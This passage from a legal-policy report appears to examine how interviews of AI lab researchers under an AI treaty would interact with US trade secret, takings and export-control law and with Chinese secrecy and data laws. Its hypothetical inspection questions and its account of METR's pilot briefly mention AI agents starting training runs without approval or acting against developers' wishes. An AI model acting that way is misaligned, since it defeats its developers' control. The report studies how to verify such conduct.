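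The court also considers how valuable and how widely available the information was, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. That last factor would work badly for AI, because labs often arrive at similar methods within months of each other and staff move between them. If a Chinese lab used A's method six months after the interview, an inspector or a former employee might have disclosed it, or someone in China might have thought of it independently. Because the burden of proof is on the government, taxpayers could end up paying for leaks that inspectors did not cause, and a leading training method might be worth billions of dollars.

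An AI statute could reduce this risk by requiring a US official to record every interview. The government could then show what A had and had not told the inspectors. Without a recording, it would have to prove that A had left something out of a conversation in which it took no part.

### Punishing inspectors and states that leak

The U.S. Code also lets the Attorney General recover the money by suing a foreign country that refuses to reimburse the United States, if one of its nationals caused the loss while acting on its instructions as an inspector. The inspector and any foreign person or company that knowingly helped or encouraged the leak face at least ten years of sanctions, including frozen assets and a ban on loans from American banks. Inspectors, their spouses and their young children can also be barred from entering the United States.

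A country that knowingly encouraged a leak faces at least five years without American arms, most economic aid, bank loans or landing rights for its airlines. The president can waive these sanctions for national security reasons or suspend them if the country pays full compensation.

American officials who knowingly disclose protected business information face up to five years in prison. The Act extends this rule to OPCW staff, but the OPCW would probably have to waive an inspector's immunity before an American court could try the case.

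These penalties would probably deter an individual inspector, but they are less suited to deterring China. The United States already refuses to sell China arms, so a ban on arms sales would change nothing. The bans on bank loans and landing rights would hurt China, but it would almost certainly retaliate. In October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies connected to Ding. The OFAC notice *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) identifies the law the department used, which already allows sanctions for serious trade secret theft. China's commerce ministry objected the next day and promised "necessary measures", ABC News reported. A similar dispute over an inspector's leak could endanger the treaty, so a president might prefer to pay the company and say nothing.

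Some of the leaks companies fear could come from the American government. The 1998 Act exempts their information from public records requests, but requires the government to disclose it when the government decides that disclosure is in the national interest. The company normally gets 30 days' notice and can ask for a hearing. AI labs would probably want Congress to remove this requirement or limit it to emergencies.

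### When revealing a secret is a taking

The 1998 Act builds on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides to get permission to sell them. The Court's decision depended on the law in force when the company submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, companies had notice under the law that the agency might disclose some data. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted under those terms, because it had chosen to submit the data in return for the right to sell its products.

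The Court also held that Monsanto could not block the disclosures in advance, because it could sue for compensation afterwards. If Congress guarantees labs a way to claim compensation, as it did for chemical companies, a lab will find it much harder to use the Takings Clause to stop an interview.

Congress might also reduce the cost by telling labs in advance what inspectors may ask and making inspections a condition of permission to train or release frontier models. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, resembles the pesticide system in this respect. Later decisions make it less certain that this approach would work. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that selling raisins, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, was not a special benefit that the government could grant in return for giving up property. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*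 (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients, even though the state was trying to protect public health.

A frontier model seems closer to the pesticides in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* than to the raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, but advance notice would not cover methods that labs developed before the law passed. The government would probably have to compensate labs if those methods leaked. It would have a better defence if inspectors learned a secret but did not disclose it, because the lab could still keep competitors from using it. That defence would be weaker if the inspector worked for a government that supports those competitors.

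Scher and colleagues mention the Takings Clause as a way for the United States to move AI chips into monitored facilities, but they do not discuss whether the government would also have to pay for secrets revealed in interviews.

### What outside assessors do now

Some AI companies already let outsiders see confidential research. Their agreements with the outsiders avoid most of these legal problems because the owner of the secrets consents in advance.

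In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The METR staff can publish their findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report, a point Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR may say that Anthropic removed something and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

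METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

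METR still disagreed with the company despite the redactions. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined a pilot in which METR studied their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing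 important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Redactions may therefore depend heavily on the subject. METR's pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, while the October assessment examined the pace of Anthropic's research, which is information rivals would value.

A treaty could copy the basic arrangement, in which an assessor sees the evidence but reports mainly conclusions. This suits a question such as Q2, on whether an AI agent started a training run, because the inspectors' governments need little more than a yes or no. The treaty could also copy METR's right to disclose when a redaction affected its findings, which would be better than letting a lab delete evidence without anyone being told.

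But a treaty can borrow only so much from this model. Anthropic chose METR, could presumably stop working with it, and could sue it in an American court for breaking a confidentiality agreement. It could do none of this with a Chinese official. China would also have little reason to trust a report if an American company had removed the best evidence from it. An international assessor acceptable to both governments would fit the model better, particularly if neither the company nor its home government could redact the report alone.

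### Whether the secrets are already lost

Choussat and Khoja expect inspections to expose few secrets that labs would not lose anyway. They argue that even a lab that stopped its everyday leaks would be hard to protect from another state, which could bribe or coerce staff, break into networks, or plant spyware through the hardware supply chain. A lab that raced ahead would therefore soon leak enough for its rival to catch up.

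Determined spies could probably obtain a great deal. Ding, for example, copied files from Google for about a year. But stealing secrets takes time, and the thief may get an incomplete or outdated version. Stolen files also often lack the reasoning behind the work, so an inspector who can ask a researcher why the first three versions of a method failed may learn more than a spy with 14,000 pages of documents.

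Theft and lawful disclosure also have different legal consequences. If someone steals a method, its owner can sue, prosecutors can bring charges, and the State Department can sanction the companies that benefit. If the owner's engineer lawfully explains the method to an inspector, none of these remedies applies to the disclosure itself, although later misuse could still violate the treaty. The labs clearly believe they still have secrets worth protecting, since Anthropic redacted METR's evidence.

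Choussat and Khoja's argument is more useful for deciding how much compensation to pay. If a method was already circulating among competitors, the lab lost less when an inspector learned it. The 1998 Act makes the availability of the information one factor a court considers. But a general risk of espionage alone would not show that a particular secret had already leaked.

### Engineer A's answers to Q1 and Q3

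The risk to A depends on who asks the questions and what the lab has permitted.

If an American agency subpoenas A, the NDA should not prevent A from answering either question. A could name the projects since January for Q1 and explain how the training method works for Q3. But the agency, like the official who relays an answer, would need authority from Congress before sending a trade secret to the treaty body or to China.

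If A volunteers to speak to an international inspector without the lab's permission, answering Q1 would probably breach the NDA. The lab might fire A, but it would struggle to prove that naming a project caused much financial loss. Answering Q3 is more serious because the lab could sue under trade secret law and ask a court to stop A from saying more. If the inspector is a Chinese official, answering Q3 could also lead to charges under section 1831. Even answering Q1 could be risky if the project's name and purpose revealed an unpublished research direction.

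Inspectors could avoid much of the conflict with trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements by asking for less detail. Before asking how a method works, they could ask whether it falls into a category the treaty restricts, such as methods that greatly reduce the computing power needed for training. A "no" supported by test results might be enough. If not, a few agreed-upon specialists could hear the technical explanation and report only whether the treaty allows the method.

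The lab could also authorise A in writing to answer both questions fully. That would settle the contract and trade secret problems, but the lab cannot waive the government's controls on sending technology abroad.

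## Export controls on what a researcher says

Even if the lab agrees to an interview, Engineer A's answer could be an illegal export under either of two sets of US rules. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that hosts chemical weapons inspectors, also runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial technology, including technology with military uses. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and are stricter.

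As of December 2026, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restrict sharing knowledge about advanced chips much more than sharing knowledge about training AI models. A researcher could probably explain many training methods without a licence, even to a Chinese inspector. But the Commerce Department can change the rules very quickly, so a treaty shouldn't rely on the current ones.

### How a spoken answer becomes an export

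The EAR define technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. It can take the form of "written or oral communications", according to *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon's export control office. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, people release technology if they discuss it with a foreign person or let a foreign person inspect something that reveals it. A researcher could therefore release technology by explaining it or by leaving source code open on a screen.

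Releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, for example, an Indian who becomes a British citizen counts as British, even if they keep their Indian citizenship. The rule covers visiting diplomats and technical experts, but BIS exempts people with green cards or asylum, so a lab can share technology with them as freely as with an American.

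Moving the interview to a neutral country would not avoid these rules, because a release abroad is also an export.

Most exports do not need a licence, however. To find out whether an answer does, a lab's lawyer would ask:

1. Is the information "technology" at all?
2. Do the EAR exclude it, for example because the lab has published it?
3. Is it on the Commerce Control List, which sets out the items that BIS controls most closely?
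4. Does sending it to this country, person or use require a licence, and does an exception apply?

Q2, on whether an AI agent started a training run without approval, and Q4, on who ordered it, should raise no problem under the EAR, because a yes or no, or a manager's name, does not help anyone develop or produce anything. Most answers to Q1, on A's work since January, are also safe if A describes projects only in general terms. Q3, on how the training method works, is the difficult question.

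### Published work and fundamental research

A researcher may discuss anything the lab has published. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes technology made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, such as on a website or at an open conference.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also exclude the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Much university work qualifies, but an AI company's unpublished work usually does not. Once a company decides to keep its results proprietary, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats any technology in them as subject to the EAR. A researcher could therefore explain the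 company's published paper on a method, but the exclusion would not cover details the company left out to stay ahead of competitors.

Telling an inspector something in confidence does not count as publishing it, so the confidentiality that companies want from a treaty body keeps the researcher's answer subject to export rules.

### Which AI knowledge needs a licence

Chip technology is the main concern. BIS controls technology that is "required" to develop, produce or use an item on the control list, according to the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*. The list includes advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that in December 2024 BIS added or revised sixteen entries covering high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory in AI chips), chipmaking equipment,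 and related software and technology.

Several AI labs design their own chips, and an engineer who explains such a chip's circuits is probably releasing controlled technology. Explaining how to write efficient code for a chip is probably not a release, because BIS has read "use" to mean all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing together, and advice on writing code covers at most operation.

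A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the chip controls to more countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule requires licences to send advanced computing items and related technology to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as well as to China and other countries already covered. This could complicate Baker and colleagues' suggestion to hire interviewers from third countries, since Brazil and Singapore would otherwise be natural choices.

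The same rule removed the only control written specifically for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created a control list entry, 4E091, for "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) noted in May 2026 that the Diffusion Rule had not been rescinded. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it eighteen months after the Trump administration's announcement. Morrison Foerster confirms that entry 4E091 has been removed.

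Without that entry, BIS has no general control on model weights to which it could tie a training method. Most such methods are probably "EAR99", the label for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list. EAR99 technology can usually go to China without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted. Some knowledge is on the control list, such as how to develop certain hacking tools, which a lab might know if it trains models to find security flaws.

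### How quickly the rules can change

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A later version, Fable 5.2, is publicly available.

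The directive concerned access to the models, so it might not have covered an explanation of how Anthropic trained them. But Commerce could write a similar order for a training method. BIS can also put technology under a temporary control while it decides on a permanent classification. After either step, an interview that was legal when the inspectors requested it could be illegal by the time they arrive.

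A researcher might challenge such an order under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. A spoken explanation is more clearly speech. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the federal appeals court covering California read the arms export law narrowly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment, but let the government control technical data directly related to specific weapons. Courts would probably also accept narrow controls on proprietary chip designs.

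### When a lab's military work falls under the ITAR

The ITAR cover "defense articles" on the US Munitions List and technical data about them. The definition of technical data excludes general scientific principles, public information and general descriptions of what a system does, as Berkeley Lab explains in its guidance for researchers.

Selling a model to the military does not by itself bring it under the ITAR. A chatbot that summarises documents for the Pentagon is still a commercial product. But if the lab adapts the model to guide a missile or coordinate armed drones, the adapted software and the know-how behind it could be technical data. If A worked on that project, even answering Q1 could be a problem, particularly if the contract was classified.

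The ITAR are also stricter about an inspector's nationality than the EAR, which count only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. A British inspector who was once a Chinese citizen would count as British under the EAR, but as both British and Chinese under the ITAR. The State Department's general policy is to refuse arms licences for China.

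If a lab does not know which rules apply to a project, it can ask the State Department for a formal decision. It should ask before an inspection is announced, because the researcher could not wait for an answer during the interview.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors may hear

The EAR already contain licence exceptions for two international inspectorates. These exceptions are standing permissions to export without applying for a licence each time. Both are in *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

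The IAEA exception covers only "commodities or software" for official safeguards use, such as monitoring equipment sent to the agency's Vienna headquarters. It does not cover technology, so it would not permit a spoken explanation. This omission matters less for nuclear inspectors because much sensitive nuclear know-how falls under separate Energy Department rules, which authorise work under the US safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

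The exception for the OPCW, which inspects chemical plants, is much closer to what an AI treaty needs. It covers controlled technology relating to an inspection site, including what foreign inspectors learn by looking at equipment or through "oral communication" in the United States or abroad. Inspectors may also use what they learned in the United States when they work elsewhere. The text does not exclude Chinese members of an inspection team.

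The exception applies only if the confidentiality of business information is "strictly protected". It does not cover samples collected in the United States, and it covers "600 series" items (mostly less sensitive military goods) only when they go to a group of close allies. It also does not override the ITAR, so inspectors still need government authorisation to receive arms technology. BIS's inspection rule makes the company responsible for pointing out such technology to the host team, "if known".

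That last qualification is a weakness because an engineer can mention something controlled in the middle of a sentence, whereas a chemical company can mark the relevant documents and equipment before inspectors arrive. An AI lab would have to brief A on which subjects to avoid, and the host team would need someone who understood the technology well enough to interrupt.

The U.S. Senate also protected export controls when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Condition 7 of its resolution required the president to certify before ratification that nothing in the Convention obliged the United States to weaken its export controls. The president also had to certify that countries could keep controls on chemicals and related technology for foreign policy or national security reasons.

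Condition 7 did not prevent the OPCW exception, because the United States could still relax its own rules. The Senate would probably demand a similar condition for an AI treaty, so that China could not use the treaty to challenge American chip controls. That condition should still allow an exception limited to interviews.

### Engineer A explains the method to a British inspector

Suppose A answers Q3 by explaining an unpublished way of choosing training data. That method is probably EAR99 technology, so A would not need a licence to tell a British inspector about it.

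If the method depends on a chip that the lab designed, A's explanation of the design may include controlled technology. Some chip technology needs authorisation even for export to Britain, but exceptions for close allies cover much of it.

One of those exceptions covers many exports to "cooperating governments" and might help if the inspector works for a British ministry. According to the eCFR, an international organisation qualifies only if all its members are cooperating governments, which excludes the United Nations and the World Bank. The exception therefore would not help if the inspector works for a treaty body that includes China.

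The inspector's nationality also matters less if the answer will be passed on to another country. If A and the lab know that a British inspector's notes will reach Beijing, as they would under the MIRI draft, BIS could reasonably treat the answer as an export to China.

### Engineer A explains the method to a Chinese inspector

If A explains only how the lab chooses its training data, A probably still doesn't need a licence, unless Commerce has issued a specific order. But the lab would have to check whom the inspector works for. Commerce's Entity List names foreign organisations that generally cannot receive American technology without a licence, even if the technology is EAR99. Commerce added Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, to the list in January 2025. China might want to send experts from such companies because those experts understand the work best. A separate rule restricts exports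 for military intelligence.

If A explains the chip design, the lab would very likely need a licence, and Commerce would probably refuse to grant one. Some of BIS's newer chip controls have excluded deemed exports so that companies could keep their foreign engineers. That exclusion might cover a conversation in California, but not the report the inspector sends to Beijing.

| What A describes | British inspector | Chinese inspector |
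|---|---|---|
| A published method | No licence | No licence |
| Whether an agent started a run, or who ordered it | No licence under the EAR | No licence under the EAR |
| An unpublished training method | Usually no licence | Usually no licence, unless the recipient or use is restricted |
| The design of an advanced AI chip | Sometimes a licence; exceptions often apply | Very likely a licence, which Commerce would probably refuse |
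| Technical data about a weapon | State Department authorisation | Authorisation that the State Department would almost certainly refuse |

The table assumes that Commerce has issued no special order about the method, and that a British inspector's notes stay with allied governments. An export licence would not protect A from a trade secret lawsuit. Engineer B would have to consider China's own controls on technology exports.

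### Who would be liable

Both the researcher and the company can be liable. A wilful violation of the EAR is punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving that the violator knew a licence was required.

Deemed export cases under the EAR have mostly led to civil settlements with companies. Intevac, a California manufacturer, agreed in 2014 to pay $115,000 after releasing controlled technology to a Russian employee without a licence. If a lab arranges an interview and tells A to answer, the lab would be the more likely target of enforcement, because it is better placed than A to classify its technology in advance. If A volunteers against the lab's instructions, A would bear most of the risk.

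Individuals have gone to prison under the arms rules. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The company he worked with pleaded guilty. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2011, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was illegal, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List. An engineer who ignored a lawyer's warning could be in a similar position.

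An interview could also expose an earlier violation. Suppose A has no green card and tells inspectors, in answer to Q1, that A has spent the year designing chips. If the lab needed a licence and never got one, A has revealed the lab's offence. BIS enforces the EAR, so if it led the host team for AI as it does at chemical plants, its officials would be in the room. Labs would cooperate more readily if the statute barred BIS from using interview answers in export cases, or if another agency led the host team.

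### A general licence for treaty interviews

The simplest solution is a new licence exception for AI treaty interviews, modelled on the OPCW one. It should cover:

- technology and source code that a person reveals in an authorised interview, whether in speech, in writing or on a screen;
- every inspector the United States has accepted, whatever their nationality or employer;
- the inspectors' reports to the treaty body and member governments, which could use the information only to check compliance.

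It should exclude ITAR technology and the details of chip design and manufacture, unless the US government approves a particular answer. This would hinder inspectors little, because they rarely need a circuit diagram to learn whether a lab has broken a limit on training or research. The head of the host team should be able to stop an answer that strays into an excluded subject. An engineer who follows that official's instructions in good faith should not be liable if the official is wrong.

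The exception would also have to limit what the treaty body passes on. The unfiltered sharing in the MIRI draft would conflict with a confidentiality condition like the OPCW's. The treaty body could probably satisfy such a condition by having a few specialists report only their conclusions, as they would for trade secrets.

BIS could probably create the exception by regulation, without waiting for Congress. But it could also withdraw the regulation quickly, since its rules can take effect on the day they are published, as the November rule did. Congress should therefore put the exception in the implementing legislation and state that it overrides any later order directed at a single company or method.

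If American officials question A and pass on the answers, an existing licence exception might be enough. According to the eCFR, US agencies may export technology without a licence to carry out a lawful government programme with foreign governments or international organisations. The exception does not apply when an agency forwards material on behalf of someone outside the US government, and it does not override other statutes. A lawyer could argue that an official who reads out China's questions and sends back A's answers is only forwarding them. That argument would be weaker if the agency chose the questions itself and removed chip designs from the transcript before sending it.

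## Chinese secrecy, intelligence and data laws

Some of the lists that define state secrets in China are themselves secret, so Engineer B's lawyer in Beijing often could not check whether an answer is a state secret, whereas a lawyer in California can usually look up whether one needs an export licence.

None of the main Chinese statutes mentions treaty interviews. Most ban only disclosures that officials have not approved, so the Chinese government could make B's interview lawful by approving it. Without approval, B would take a serious risk, partly because after B has answered a question, investigators can ask for a ruling on whether the answer was secret.

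### What counts as a state secret

The State Secrets Law dates from 1988, and China's legislature last revised it in February 2024. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2024, English translation) defines state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that officials have identified by legal procedures and that only a limited number of people may know for a set period. The subjects include defence, diplomacy, the economy, and science and technology. Companies and ordinary citizens must also guard state secrets, so B could not argue that the duty applies only to officials.

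The list of subjects also includes matters that China has promised foreigners it would keep confidential. If China promised in an AI treaty to keep interviews confidential, it could treat the questions and answers as state secrets.

The power to classify belongs mainly to government bodies. NPC Observer's comparison of the old and new Chinese texts, *保守国家秘密法（修订）*, shows that central and provincial bodies can classify information as top secret, secret or confidential. City governments can use only the lower two levels. These bodies can also authorise other organisations to classify, including some that do secret work for them.

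Officials share the detailed lists of secret matters only with people they think need them. A list can itself be a state secret under the classification rules of the secrecy bureau (国家保密局), *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025).

### When a company's research becomes a state secret

Most of a private lab's work is probably not a state secret. The 2025 rules forbid officials from classifying trade secrets or anything already public. A training method that a company hides from its rivals is a typical trade secret, so the rules seem to prevent officials from classifying it.

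Older rules on scientific secrets, the science ministry and secrecy bureau's *科学技术保密规定* (2015), may instead require classification. Article 9 requires it if a leak could affect national security and interests and reduce the country's "international competitiveness" in science and technology. A method worth hiding from rivals might well meet that test. The 2025 rules are newer and deal specifically with classification, so they should prevail in a direct conflict. But an official could avoid the conflict by deciding that the method is a state secret and therefore not a trade secret.

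Article 9 also covers scientific matters whose leak would harm China's reputation or foreign relations. Proof that a Beijing lab had broken the treaty would probably harm both. An official could argue that a truthful "yes" to Q2, on whether an AI agent started a training run without approval, was a state secret because it would be evidence of a breach. The rules cover only matters in research plans, projects and results, but a training run is arguably part of a project.

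A company's research could become secret in several ways:

- The lab does classified work for the state. Under the State Council's implementing regulation, 国务院's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), work that summarises or elaborates on classified material takes on the same classification. The client must sign a secrecy agreement with the company, so B would probably know about this.
- The lab asks. The 2015 rules require a company, or even an individual, that produces something meeting the Article 9 test to protect it and apply for classification.
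- The status is unclear. An organisation that handles state secrets must provisionally protect a matter that seems to qualify but is on no list. It has ten working days to report the matter, and the secrecy authority has another ten to decide. A short inspection could end before anyone knew whether B was free to answer.
- Someone combines harmless data. A year of run logs might together reveal the scale of a state-backed project, even if no single log does.

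If investigators suspect a leak, they can ask the secrecy authority whether the information was a state secret. The State Council's regulation gives the authority 30 days to answer, with a possible extension of another 30. B could therefore learn whether the information was officially secret only after being suspected of leaking it.

The case of Xue Feng, an American geologist born in China, shows the danger. He had arranged the sale of a database about China's oil industry to his American employer. In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison for obtaining state secrets and illegally supplying them abroad. His defence argued that the data was commercially available and that officials had classified it only after the sale.

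### Work secrets

Article 64, added in the 2024 revision, covers work secrets, which are unclassified information that state bodies and related organisations produce or obtain while performing their functions. The State Council's regulation requires each central agency to define the work secrets in its field, and it prescribes disciplinary action for people responsible for serious leaks.

B's ordinary research probably would not qualify, because a private lab training its own models is not performing an official function. But an unpublished instruction from a regulator might qualify, and B could reveal one by answering Q4, about who ordered the run.

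The legal risk is greater when the recipient is foreign. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally supplies "state secrets or intelligence" to a foreign organisation. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison, or up to life in especially serious cases. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that concern national security and interests. It also said that a person who supplies a document with no secrecy marking can be guilty if they knew or should have known that it concerned national security. Disclosing an unmarked instruction could therefore lead to prosecution.

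### Who can approve telling a foreigner

The 2010 version of the State Secrets Law named the relevant central or provincial department as the body that could approve giving a secret to a foreigner. Article 37 of the 2024 version requires organisations only to follow "relevant state provisions". The State Council's regulation also requires them to assess the disclosure, sign a secrecy agreement and supervise compliance. Further rules may copy the system that governs data exports, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*.

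The 2015 rules still determine who can approve sharing scientific secrets. A central ministry or a provincial department can approve sharing those classified as confidential, but only a central ministry can approve sharing those classified as secret. Organisations should not share top secret science abroad unless it is truly necessary, and then both the responsible ministry and the national science authority must agree.

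This system could accommodate treaty interviews. China could approve an agreed set of questions in advance, and the treaty body could sign the secrecy agreement. But B could not get approval alone, because these procedures are written for organisations. The secrecy agreement could also conflict with the unfiltered sharing in the MIRI draft.

### How much the 2024 revision changed

Foreign lawyers have mostly worried that the revision gives officials more discretion. The law firm Winston & Strawn regards most of the changes as modernisation, but says the law does not clearly define work secrets. It concludes that the revision and a new Hong Kong security law together widen the range of information that China's secrecy rules cover. Hong Kong would therefore be a poor neutral location for an interview. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, notes that central authorities can let lower bodies decide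 what is secret in limited circumstances.

The drafting history partly supports this reading. The October 2023 draft defined work secrets as matters whose leak would hinder an organisation's normal functions or harm national security or the public interest. The final text, as NPC Observer reproduces it, requires only that a leak would have "certain adverse effects".

Geotechnopolit argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that the revision mostly restates existing practice. A 2005 law already required civil servants to keep work secrets, and the United States has a similar category called Controlled Unclassified Information. A 2014 regulation already let secrecy inspectors question people and read documents. Some changes also limit officials, who must now define secret matters by what is "necessary and reasonable" and review existing secrets every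 year. Geotechnopolit concedes that the clause on work secrets is ambiguous and says officials should not extend it to ordinary companies.

The rules issued since then mostly support Geotechnopolit on work secrets, because they put the duty on government bodies. But the dispute matters less for a treaty interview than it seems. Ross (2024) notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the revision kept the old definition of state secrets, which was already broad, so B's legal position would have been almost as uncertain under the 2010 law.

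### Espionage and trade secrets

The Counter-Espionage Law covers more than spying for an intelligence agency. Under Article 4, espionage includes working with any foreign organisation to "steal, pry into, purchase or illegally provide" state secrets, intelligence or, since the 2023 revision, other documents and data related to national security and interests.

A treaty body or an American agency would count as a foreign organisation, so whether Article 4 applied would depend mainly on whether B provided information "illegally". If Chinese legislation authorised B to answer, the disclosure would be legal and Article 4 should not apply. If B volunteered information without permission, prosecutors would only have to show that it concerned national security, and they could argue that about almost anything at a leading AI lab.

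B could also face legal risk if an inspector were an intelligence officer, because Article 4 separately covers accepting tasks from a foreign spy organisation or its agents. The United States might want intelligence officers on its inspection team because they know how people hide programmes. If B agreed to send one of these officers a document later, Chinese investigators might treat the request as a task. China would probably insist on vetting the team, as the United States does with chemical inspectors.

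Information that does not concern national security can still be a trade secret. Since 2021, anyone who illegally supplies trade secrets to a foreign organisation has faced up to five years in prison under China's Criminal Law, or more in serious cases. This offence resembles the one in the American economic espionage law, except that the foreign recipient doesn't have to be a government. New trade secret rules that took effect on 1 June 2026 expressly cover data, algorithms and code, according to Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws*. As in California, the lab can remove this obstacle by giving B written permission.

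### Data and evidence for foreign authorities

Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to "foreign judicial or law enforcement" bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. In serious cases, a company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the people responsible up to 500,000 yuan.

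Whether Article 36 covers a treaty inspector depends on who employs the inspector. An international treaty body is not obviously a foreign law enforcement body, because it belongs to no single country and cannot punish anyone. An American agency that can fine or prosecute AI companies very likely is one, because the Chinese term for law enforcement covers regulators as well as police. If a team includes officials from both, B should assume that Article 36's ban applies.

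It also depends on how B answers. The law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form. Handing over run logs, or reading them aloud from a screen, would probably count as providing stored data. Describing a training run from memory probably would not, although a cautious lawyer might not want B to test this.

Article 36 also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined. An AI treaty could therefore supply the procedure by naming the Chinese authority that approves requests and setting a deadline. The agreement that let American audit inspectors question people in China had to address a similar approval problem.

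The International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law (2018) is narrower because it concerns criminal cases. Article 4 bars people and organisations in China from giving foreign countries "evidence materials" or other assistance covered by the law without official consent. Foreigners also need consent to carry out investigative activities covered by the law in China. An interview that only checks whether a state is complying with a treaty should therefore fall outside the law. A further provision applies similar rules to criminal cooperation with international organisations, so using a treaty body would not avoid the law if the interview served a prosecution.

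Article 4 would be much more likely to apply if American inspectors could pass B's answers to prosecutors, as the 1998 chemical weapons statute requires officials to do with inspection information. A ban on using interview answers in criminal cases would therefore help under both Chinese and American law.

### Technology exports

China has two main sets of rules on exporting technology. The older one, a State Council regulation on technology imports and exports, covers transfers abroad through "trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation". Under it, the commerce ministry issues a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without a licence, or at all. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing for a sale of TikTok, the ministry added content-recommendation algorithms and some speech technologies to the catalogue. Those entries covered particular uses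 of AI rather than large-model training in general.

A treaty interview is neither trade nor investment, and "economic and technological cooperation" describes it awkwardly. B would therefore have a good argument that the older rules do not apply, even to a listed technology.

The Export Control Law of 2020 is harder to avoid. It applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation "provides" a controlled item to a foreign person or organisation, and controlled items include technical data. Like the American rule on deemed exports, it could cover a conversation held entirely within China. B would need a licence from the commerce ministry only if the technology were on a control list or under a temporary control. But Article 32 bans giving foreigners information about export controls if this might endanger national security and interests, and it has no express procedure for getting permission.

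Chinese officials can also use these rules before it is clear that they apply. In January 2026 the commerce ministry opened a formal review under export control and technology transfer rules of Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, according to Techweez (2026). An engineer would have to consider the possibility of such scrutiny as well as the published lists.

### What the National Intelligence Law requires

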